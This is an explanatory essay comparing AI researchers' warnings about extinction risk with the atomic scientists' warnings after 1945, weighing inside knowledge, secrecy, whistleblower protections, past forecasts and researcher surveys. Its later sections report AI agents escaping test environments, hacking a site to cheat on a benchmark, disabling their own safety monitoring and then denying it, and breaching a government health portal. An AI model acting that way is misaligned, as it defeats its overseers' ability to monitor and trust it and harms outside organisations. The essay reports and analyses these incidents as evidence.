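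People can learn a good deal about a technology without building it. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Harry Collins and Robert Evans, 2002) distinguishes the ability to do a field's work from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. A regulator or reporter who spends years among AI researchers can acquire interactional expertise and learn to tell a serious claim from a silly one.

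The bomb's makers did not fully understand even the bomb. Before the first test, physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it, ran a betting pool on the size of the explosion. Their guesses ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT, and the actual yield was about 20,000. The makers also underestimated radiation sickness, which killed thousands of people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *A Very Pleasant Way to Die* (Malloy, 2012) recounts that planners expected the blast to kill anyone close enough to receive a lethal dose of radiation. Some of the project's medical staff knew more about the danger, but little of that knowledge reached the people who planned the attacks.

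### From physics to world government

Even so, the atomic scientists knew more than anyone outside the project about how the bomb worked, how much of a city it would destroy and how hard it would be for another industrial country to build one, but they had no such advantage in diplomacy.

In March 1946, TIME profiled the atomic scientists. The younger ones ran the Federation of American Scientists from an attic on K Street in Washington. They were almost broke, and nine out of ten had never voted. The magazine called them "naively ignorant of politics", but added that they "had been near the bomb; they knew what it could do". Their chairman, William Higinbotham, was a 35-year-old who had worked on electronics at Los Alamos and was lobbying 70 hours a week. He and his colleagues hoped to tell everyone in the government what an atomic war would mean. Their wartime work qualified them to do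 that, but it had taught them much less about how to prevent such a war.

The gap was widest when scientists called for a world government. Albert Einstein became the campaign's most famous voice, though he had not worked on the bomb. In the *Atlantic Monthly* of November 1945, he proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union found a world government and entrust it with the secret of the bomb. Sumner Welles, the second-ranking official in the State Department until 1943, replied in the same magazine two months later. He thought the Soviet government was very unlikely to accept the plan, and preferred to build on the United Nations.

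In a 1947 open letter, four prominent Soviet scientists attacked world government as a cover for American domination. Scientists in Stalin's Soviet Union could hardly have written anything else, but that in itself supported Welles's view of Moscow. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr raised a more general objection in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949). He argued that advocates had shown world government to be desirable and assumed that it was therefore attainable. He thought governments depend on an existing community, and that no constitution could create such a community among nations that did not trust each other.

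The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) calls this kind of overreach "epistemic trespassing", passing judgement in a field where one lacks the evidence or the skills to judge well. He also points out that many important questions belong to several fields, so no specialist can answer them alone. International control of the bomb was one of these. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, was one of five consultants who worked out the American government's Acheson–Lilienthal Report in early 1946. They rejected a treaty that relied on inspection alone, partly because many steps in producing fuel for power stations are also steps towards a bomb. They proposed that an international agency should own and run the dangerous plants. Diplomats would have struggled to see the need for this without a physicist, but Oppenheimer could not use physics to predict whether Stalin would agree.

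AI researchers face the same difficulty when they explain why they keep building. Samuel Marks and Jacob Coxon both reported that developers continue partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise win. That belief is a prediction about competitors and foreign governments, and training models gives nobody special insight into either. Coxon told Axios that the case for pushing ahead sometimes reflected "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China." A listener can trust what the labs' researchers say about their models and still doubt their explanation of why nobody can slow down.

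### What AI insiders can see

Employees of a frontier lab use unreleased models, read internal test results and hear what colleagues say in private. For this reason, Axios argued in September 2026 that it seemed "reckless not to take them seriously", yet the same article called their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". The second judgement is too sweeping, because outsiders can check some of the claims Coxon and Evan Hubinger made much more fully than others.

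| Claim | What it rests on | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers fear extinction, and executives say so in private (Coxon) | Conversations at work | Colleagues' public replies and executives' own statements |
| Models know when someone is testing them (Coxon) | Daily work with the models | Published experiments |
| Progress is speeding up (Coxon) | Internal results and public ones | Public results, such as mathematical proofs |
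| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Hubinger) | His job | Very little, unless the company opens its files |
| The risk of extinction is above 10 percent within a decade (Hubinger) | Judgement about future systems | The reasons for the number, but not the number itself |

Outsiders can confirm some inside knowledge, such as the claim that models recognise tests. Coxon told Axios that this was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Joe Needham and colleagues had already tested it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed AI models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The experiment supports Coxon's claim that models recognise tests, but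 it used models from early 2025, so it cannot show how well the models he used in 2026 did so.

Coxon's belief that AI is accelerating requires readers to take even less on trust. *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, in The Bhutanese, reprints an interview in which Coxon told Harry Booth of *TIME* that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He had concluded that things were speeding up and were "not under control". He thought the speed was clearest in mathematics. Booth's main example was OpenAI's announcement that about 10,000 AI agents, working for 88 hours, had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians can check a proof without relying on OpenAI's claims about its models.

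Coxon worked on pretraining, so he saw directly how quickly models were gaining ability. He saw less of the safety research, and he had spent only four months at Anthropic. Hubinger leads the research that a plan for aligning superintelligence would have to come from, so he would almost certainly know if Anthropic had one. His statement that it has none is about as strong as testimony gets, and it is hard to explain as boasting because it reflects badly on his own team.

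His figure of 10 percent, by contrast, is a forecast, because he cannot observe an extinction in an unreleased model. The Next Web rightly notes that subjective probabilities of unprecedented events "are not measurements". It helps to split such a forecast into steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher puts the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 60 percent, the chance that it escapes human control if it arrives at 40 percent, and the chance that it then kills everyone at 45 percent. The overall risk is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45, or about 11 percent.

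A lab employee has real advantages in estimating the first of these numbers and some in estimating the second. The third depends on what an uncontrolled system would try to do, how well governments and armies would respond, and how hard it is to kill eight billion people. Experience training language models helps with only part of that. Another researcher who accepted the first two numbers but put the third at 5 percent would get an overall risk of 1.2 percent, and no internal document could show which researcher was right.

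Coxon separates observation from forecast. He told CBS News, in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, that AI is safe for people to use today but could threaten humanity as it becomes more powerful. Working in a lab does not guarantee a good forecast. The computer scientist Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away.

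### Beliefs that came before the job

A warning from inside suggests that the speaker saw something there and became alarmed. Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that this is the wrong way to understand Coxon. Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI himself, thinks Coxon is technically able and sincere, but was a "long-time AGI doomer" before he joined a lab. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.)

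Goertzel's evidence is that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London institution for people who want to change politics through technology. In 2022 he also reportedly received a scholarship from a foundation that funds effective altruism, a movement in which many members treat AI as a leading threat to humanity. Goertzel admits he could not confirm the amount. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026) dates his interest back to school, where he came across the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

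If this is right, Coxon did not get the belief from his time in the labs, and his warning should count for less than one from someone who joined unworried and became worried there. The difference can be large. Suppose that people who join a lab worried are still worried three years later with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.7 if it is not. The likelihood ratio for their continued worry is about 1.3. Suppose also that people who join unworried leave worried with probability 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it is not. The likelihood ratio for their worry is 6. Continued worry is still weak evidence of danger, because someone with three years of access has had many chances to find something reassuring.

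Coxon's account falls between these cases. He told Booth that he "definitely" regretted his work on the technology, that the world had looked very different three years earlier, and that it takes time to absorb emotionally "the fact that there's a decent chance the whole thing goes wrong". He seems to have already accepted the argument in principle and found it more pressing as the models improved.

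The age of the belief also helps the people who issue these warnings. In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that concerns about extinction "go back decades" and so cannot be a corporate publicity stunt. He is right that OpenAI and Anthropic did not invent the idea. But if people who had never seen a frontier model could reach the same conclusion decades ago, the main argument for it does not depend on inside access, and outsiders are entitled to judge it.

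### What secrecy does to a warning

Someone who says "I have seen evidence that I am not allowed to show you" is asking for a great deal of trust. Both an honest insider and a bluffer could say this, and secrecy prevents colleagues who disagree from explaining why. The listener therefore cannot give the hidden evidence the same weight as evidence they can examine.

Unusually, the atomic scientists could point to an official public account of their work. On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US Army released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, a history of the bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, had commissioned it while the work was still secret. The Smyth Report, as most people called it, explained nuclear fission and outlined how the project had produced the explosive materials, uranium-235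 and plutonium. It left out how to build the weapon, including implosion, the method that set off the Nagasaki bomb.

Smyth wrote in his preface that "the ultimate responsibility for our nation's policy rests on its citizens", who needed information to exercise it. He did not expect most people to follow the physics, so he wrote for engineers and scientists outside the project, who could explain the bomb to everyone else. This gave the public a way to check the builders' basic claims with people who had not worked on the bomb. For Groves, the report also marked the limit of what the scientists could say. In the foreword he told readers not to ask project staff for more, and warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained further information without permission faced "severe penalties under the Espionage Act".

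The Army's choice of what to release also affected whom the public regarded as the experts. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz argued in a 2008 Princeton dissertation that the Smyth Report made the bomb look like the work of physicists, because the Army could safely release much of the physics but kept most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering secret. That probably increased the authority of physicists such as Oppenheimer and reduced that of the engineers and chemists who had worked alongside them.

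Even with the report in print, many scientists did not know what was off limits. Joseph Kennedy, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told TIME that the Army had forbidden work on anything connected with the bomb. The Army had not told anyone which subjects that included. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory still had close ties to the Army, and TIME reported that this was probably why he kept quiet.

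The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nearly all information about atomic weapons secret from the moment of its creation, unless the government chose to release it. In 1950 Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote an article for *Scientific American* criticising the plan to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission objected to some of the technical passages, which Bethe said were already public knowledge, and had 3,000 printed copies burned. The magazine published the article without those passages.

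AI companies rely on confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law. An employee who leaks a test result usually risks dismissal or a lawsuit, although stealing trade secrets can also be a crime. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen could be dangerous. The nearest equivalent of the Smyth Report is the system card, in which a company describes its tests of a new model. The Army decided what to publish about its own work, as AI companies do now, so readers can't assume that the Smyth Report or a system card includes the worst findings.

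### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them stayed anonymous. PBS News Hour's *Current, former employees call for OpenAI transparency* summarised their complaint as undue risk without sufficient oversight.

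The signers wrote that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, they argued, because these laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit themselves to four principles:

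1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding money that a person has already earned;
2. to set up a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation;
3. to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets;
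4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Of these, the anonymous channel would help most with credibility, because an expert could examine the evidence without the public seeing it. The public would then have to trust the expert, but a single respected body could assess many warnings and build a record that people could judge. The fourth principle is the most contentious because it lets employees decide when the other channels have failed, and a company might reasonably fear that every frustrated researcher would conclude that they had failed.

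Neither current law nor company practice goes that far. The Associated Press reported that in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers dispute OpenAI's account.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the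 investigation.

The act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably excludes pretraining researchers like Coxon. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to investigate. The act does not protect someone who posts the same evidence on X or gives it to a newspaper.

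In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group of senators introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would cover employees and contractors much more broadly, including those who report that a company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company is breaking no law. People who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and then go to court. Like SB 53, the bill is designed for reports to officials and managers rather than to the public. It went to a Senate committee and will lapse if the present Congress has not passed it when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

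### The complaint that Coxon showed no evidence

Coxon released no documents. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon's post gave the public and regulators nothing to act on. He named no project to shut down and no leader who should resign, and he shared no emails or screenshots showing that managers had ignored a warning sign. She quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected "terrible policy" to follow. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News told her that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he revealed nothing about their practices that wasn't already public.

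Coxon does not really dispute this. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. When Booth put Lorenz's criticism to him, he replied that people need only read what the companies' chief executives have said in public.

Coxon was objecting to what the companies were doing in the open, whereas whistleblowers normally expose something an organisation has hidden. Two days earlier, Jakub Pachocki had written that OpenAI was steering its research towards recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic had raised the same prospect in June. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic wanted AI labs, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors.

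Documents would also have settled less than Forlini implies. An email in which a manager overruled a failed safety test would be strong evidence of negligence, but it would not show whether superintelligence is likely to kill people. Coxon's main factual claim was about what AI developers believe, and the best evidence for that is what other developers say. Hubinger and Marks confirmed it within a day, under their own names. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". These replies came from people who chose to speak, so they cannot show how common the fear is, but an anonymous survey of all the labs' staff could measure that.

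Forlini has a stronger case about Coxon's accusation that neither company is acting responsibly. Readers need examples to judge that accusation, and Coxon's worry about Anthropic concerned shortcuts it might take later, not any he had seen it take. He could probably have described what responsible oversight would require, and where each company fell short, without revealing a trade secret.

Forlini goes too far in suggesting that Coxon proposed nothing. He had raised a temporary ban in his thread, and he told Booth that the leading companies should at a minimum agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement. Forlini also gives a reason to welcome a vague warning: other researchers may find it easier to speak if Coxon has shown that they don't first need to build a case against their employer.

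### Evidence that needs no trust in the warner

After August 1945, nobody had to rely on the atomic scientists to know what the bomb did. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government body separate from the Manhattan Project, sent investigators to Japan. In June 1946 it estimated that the bomb had killed between 70,000 and 80,000 people in Hiroshima, and reported that fire had almost completely burned out 4.4 square miles of the city. The next month, the Navy and Army set off two more bombs at Bikini Atoll while reporters and foreign observers, including Soviets, watched. In August the *New Yorker* gave an entire issue to John Hersey's account of six survivors.

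A reader could use this public evidence to estimate what a hundred such bombs would do to a hundred cities. Readers no longer had to take anyone's word for the physical part of the warning, but whether countries would build and use that many bombs was still a forecast.

The public evidence about AI comes mainly from incidents in 2026. That summer, AI models escaped from test environments, and OpenAI's hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. PBS News reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations afterwards while they added monitoring and safeguards. PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) mentions six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour that OpenAI announced in September. OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

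A few days later, OpenAI described two cases that bear more directly on control. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were simply too determined to finish the task, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

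These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot reliably control the models they already have. OpenAI had little reason to invent stories that embarrassed it, and in some cases the victim is an outside organisation that can give its own account. The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI will cause human extinction. An agent that hacks a company to raise its test score has shown that it is skilled and disregards limits, but not that it wants to harm anyone or could kill on a large scale. Such incidents would be fairly likely even if AI never became more than a costly nuisance. If they are one and a half times as likely in a world heading for extinction, someone who put the chance of extinction at 5 percent before hearing of them should raise it to about 7 percent.

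The public learns of many incidents only when a company chooses to disclose them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

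SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. But a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could reasonably conclude that it did not have to report a breach like the one in Australia, which injured nobody.

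## Past predictions and agreement among experts

A listener can make two of the checks on Goldman's list without inside access: looking up the experts' past predictions and finding out whether other experts agree with them. The atomic scientists' predictions are easier to check than the AI researchers', because many of the atomic scientists forecast the same event and it happened within a few years.

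### How soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb

The scientists' case for international control was urgent only if other countries could soon build a bomb too. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the American test in New Mexico. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin finds that almost every American forecaster expected the Soviet test later than it came.

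| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck's committee | June 1945 | 3 to 4 years to overcome the American head start | 1948–49 |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, more likely 20 | 1960–65 |
| Irving Langmuir | 1946 | 3 years | 1949 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
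| Arthur Compton | 1948 | At least 4 years, perhaps not before 1970 | 1952 or later |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | 1953 |

Groves had run the project and knew more of its secrets than anyone, yet his forecast was the worst, and it grew longer between September and November 1945. In September he told the War Department that the Soviets would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives five to twenty years, and in November he told the Senate fifteen to twenty. Langmuir's estimate was almost exactly right. He was a Nobel-winning chemist at General Electric who had visited the Soviet Union in the summer of 1945 and thought highly of its scientists. Time's *World War III Preview* reported that he scoffed at Groves.

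Gordin points out that people with more access to secrets tended to predict that the Soviet Union would take longer to build a bomb. One of Groves's secrets was that the United States and its partners had cornered 97 percent of the world's known uranium. He also thought poorly of Soviet engineers. Franck's committee had guessed correctly that so large a country must have uranium somewhere. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and admitted at a hearing in 1954 that this was "a bad guess".

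The physicists who gave short estimates deserve some credit, but less than the accuracy of their dates suggests. They had met the leading Soviet physicists before the war and rightly judged them able to work out the science. A RAND study, later reported in Time, found that Soviet atomic work began during the war, at about the same time as the American effort. But the obstacles Groves cited, such as scarce uranium and ruined industry, were what slowed the Soviet project most. Stalin overcame them by diverting resources from the civilian economy, stripping factories from Eastern Europe and spying on the Manhattan Project. Almost none of the forecasters had allowed for these measures. Groves hadn't either, although he knew more about the spying than the others did.

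Gordin adds that different people used "five years" to mean the time until a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. Some forecasters were still saying "five years" several years later. A CIA history records that the agency last gave 1953 as its estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

The scientists also sometimes underestimated their own weapon. Franck's committee had estimated that a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT could take ten years to develop. The New Mexico test produced an explosion of about that size five weeks after the committee's report, and in 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about 750 times as powerful.

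### The nuclear war that has not happened

The campaign's larger forecast was that an arms race without international control would probably end in a war that destroyed civilisation. In November 1946 the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Einstein chaired, set out to raise a million dollars and teach the public six "statements of fact". *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (Princeton Alumni Weekly, 1946) lists the statements, which can be checked against later events.

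Three of the statements have held up. Bombs became cheaper, more numerous and more destructive, no reliable military defence against them exists, and other nations learned to make them. The committee also stated that preparing for atomic war would be futile and would ruin the social order. The chemist Harold Urey, a committee member, went further. According to Time, he forecast that Americans would lose their liberties under a rigid military dictatorship long before any bombs fell. That forecast was wrong, since the United States spent the next four decades preparing for atomic war and remained a democracy.

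The fifth statement was that if war broke out, atomic bombs would be used and would "surely destroy our civilization". War broke out in Korea in 1950, and the United States fought for three years without using an atomic bomb. If the committee meant only a full-scale war between nuclear powers, the claim remains untested. The last statement was that the only solution was international control and ultimately the elimination of war. Einstein had said much the same that January. Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War* quotes him as calling the prevention of war "a virtual impossibility" while sovereign states kept their own armaments.

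Eighty years without a nuclear war count against this pessimism. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10 percent every year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would have been about one in 5,000 (0.9 to the 80th power). At 5 percent a year it would have been about one in 60, and at 1 percent about 45 in 100.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is strong evidence against predictions that war was likely within a decade, but only weak evidence against an estimate of 1 percent a year. Even that risk is frightening, because it adds up to about an even chance of war over the next 70 years. The near misses also suggest that the risk was well above zero. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the officers of a Soviet submarine under attack from American practice depth charges argued over whether to fire a nuclear torpedo.

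Part of the scientists' reasoning looks wrong in hindsight. Franck and colleagues expected an attacker to hide bombs in American cities in advance, and thought retaliation would be difficult because it depended on aircraft. Missile submarines later made retaliation almost certain, which greatly reduced the advantage of striking first. The world also never quite met the condition in the forecast, because even without an international authority that owned the dangerous plants, there were inspections, a test ban and limits on arsenals, and nobody knows what would have happened without them.

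### What AI insiders predicted

Nobody can yet tell whether the main AI warning is right, because the dates that Coxon and Hubinger gave are still years away and the Center for AI Safety's statement included no date. Listeners can, however, check insiders' smaller forecasts about AI's capabilities, its effect on jobs and its misuse.

Several forecasts of AI progress were too slow. In early 2022 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at less than 8 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. In a year-by-year forecast published in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that AI would match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Meta's Cicero was beating most human players in 2022. His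 prediction that 2026 would be the age of the AI assistant was much closer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired, wrote in June 2024 that machines would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. They now do so easily in mathematics and programming, though the claim was so loose that it would have been hard to get wrong. An engineer whom Cal Newport recalls from 2023 was wrongly certain that runaway self-improvement was months away.

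In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. In October 2025 he said the 90 percent prediction had come true inside Anthropic. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to a securities filing, Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Whether he was right depends on whose code he meant, the same problem Gordin found with "five years". The forecast was good for his own company, but most people who heard it probably thought he meant all programmers, and in that case it was much too early.

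Predictions about jobs have been less accurate. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, then working part-time at Google, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent.

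That forecast runs to 2030. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. Slower hiring would hurt beginners first, so it fits the direction of Amodei's warning. But these companies are Anthropic's customers, and the interviews cannot show national employment trends.

The record on misuse is mixed. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released the model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), whose 26 contributors included Amodei and others then at OpenAI, predicted that AI would make laborious cyberattacks much cheaper, and mostly covered the next five years or so. The forecast was sound, but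 the clearest example came nearly eight years later, in November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations.

Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Those three years have passed, and no such attack is publicly known. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices tasks in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of the tasks. This is evidence against the forecast for beginners using mid-2025 models, but the study did not test trained biologists or the more capable models of 2026.

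These are the forecasts people remember, so they are a poor sample for estimating anyone's accuracy. They do suggest that insiders have been better at predicting what models can do than what the world will do with them. The atomic scientists had the same weakness, and the extinction warning depends on both kinds of forecast. Insiders have also both overestimated and underestimated what models would be able to do, so a listener cannot correct for their errors simply by assuming that everything will take longer than the labs expect.

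### Where the builders disagreed

Not all the makers of the bomb sided with Franck and Szilard. On 16 June 1945 the Interim Committee's scientific panel, made up of Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, reported that it could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that the committee's decision five days later echoed the panel's advice. Lawrence was reportedly the last panel member to give up the idea of a demonstration.

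Compton's briefing had prompted the Franck Report, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes him as convinced that scientists should take part in the decision. But when he passed the report to the War Department, he attached a note objecting that it ignored the lives an early end to the war would save. He added that unless the United States used the bomb, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring.

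Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, refused to sign Szilard's petition for a similar reason. He wrote to Szilard in July 1945 that the only hope was to convince people the next war would be fatal, and that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince them. Teller and Lawrence later pressed for the hydrogen bomb, which Oppenheimer opposed in 1949.

A poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory in July 1945 shows how hard it can be to tell what experts think. Forty-six percent chose the most popular of five options, which was to give "a military demonstration in Japan" and then offer another chance to surrender before making full use of the weapon. Some of them may have imagined a blast over an empty area and others an attack on a military base. Only 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily, and 2 percent wanted not to use it at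 all.

These people agreed that the bomb would work and that it would be terrible, but they disagreed about whether to use it and how to prevent the next war. One dispute did concern the chance of extinction. During the war, physicists had worried that an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* reports that, according to the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of this had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later denied that there was ever any such probability and called ignition "simply impossible". Physicists had equations to settle that question, but AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk from their work.

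AI researchers therefore disagree more fundamentally. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and ran AI research at Meta for years. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that LeCun thinks the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is effectively zero. He argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that being intelligent does not make a system want to dominate. He believes engineers can build later systems to pursue only the goals people give them.

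The sceptics' predictions can be checked too. In January 2022, LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, ChatGPT could answer questions about situations like this. That error weakens his case against language models but barely affects his argument about the wish to dominate.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions adapt slowly. They also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power to change its surroundings, which they say people can limit with ordinary measures such as audits, access controls and monitoring. Amodei's premature forecasts fit their view of the economy. The escapes and disabled monitoring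 of 2026 are harder to reconcile with their view of control, although they could reply that people caught the problems before they led to disaster.

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that governments should not rely on anyone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from a theory. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no tested theory for predicting it, so in their view the estimates are only feelings expressed as numbers. This objection applies equally to LeCun's estimate of zero and Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent.

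### Surveys of AI researchers

Individual dissenters cannot show how common a view is. The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group whose lead researcher is Katja Grace. In late 2023 it invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 (about 14 percent) replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents put the chance of disaster at 5 percent or more.

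The survey defined disaster as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the figure also covers outcomes in which people survive but lose control for good. The wording of the question also affected the answers. Researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that AI would cause such an outcome for any reason. A separate group gave a median of 10 percent for the chance that it would happen because people were unable to control AI. The second figure should be lower, since loss of control is only one way AI could cause a disaster.

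Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

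If researchers like Dietterich did not take part because of the questions, the published figures are too high. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who also ignored the invitation, suspects that busy senior people were less likely to reply, but she does not say whether this would raise or lower the figures. The share of researchers giving 5 percent or more would fall from half to about 7 percent if everyone who did not reply would have answered below 5 percent, and rise to about 93 percent if they would all have answered 5 percent or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but with a 14 percent response rate, the true share could lie anywhere in a wide range between them.

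Grace replied that the world should have at least one survey of whether AI researchers are worried about extinction. The figures support the modest conclusion that well over a thousand published researchers thought the risk was too large to ignore, but they cannot show that the risk is 5 percent. The researchers also gave them three years ago, before most of the progress and incidents that now alarm insiders.

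Field ran a smaller survey more recently, emailing 1,090 people and receiving 111 replies (10 percent). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements rather than giving probabilities. About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, and 42 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. Some respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated, so the 77 percent figure does not measure how alarmed respondents were.

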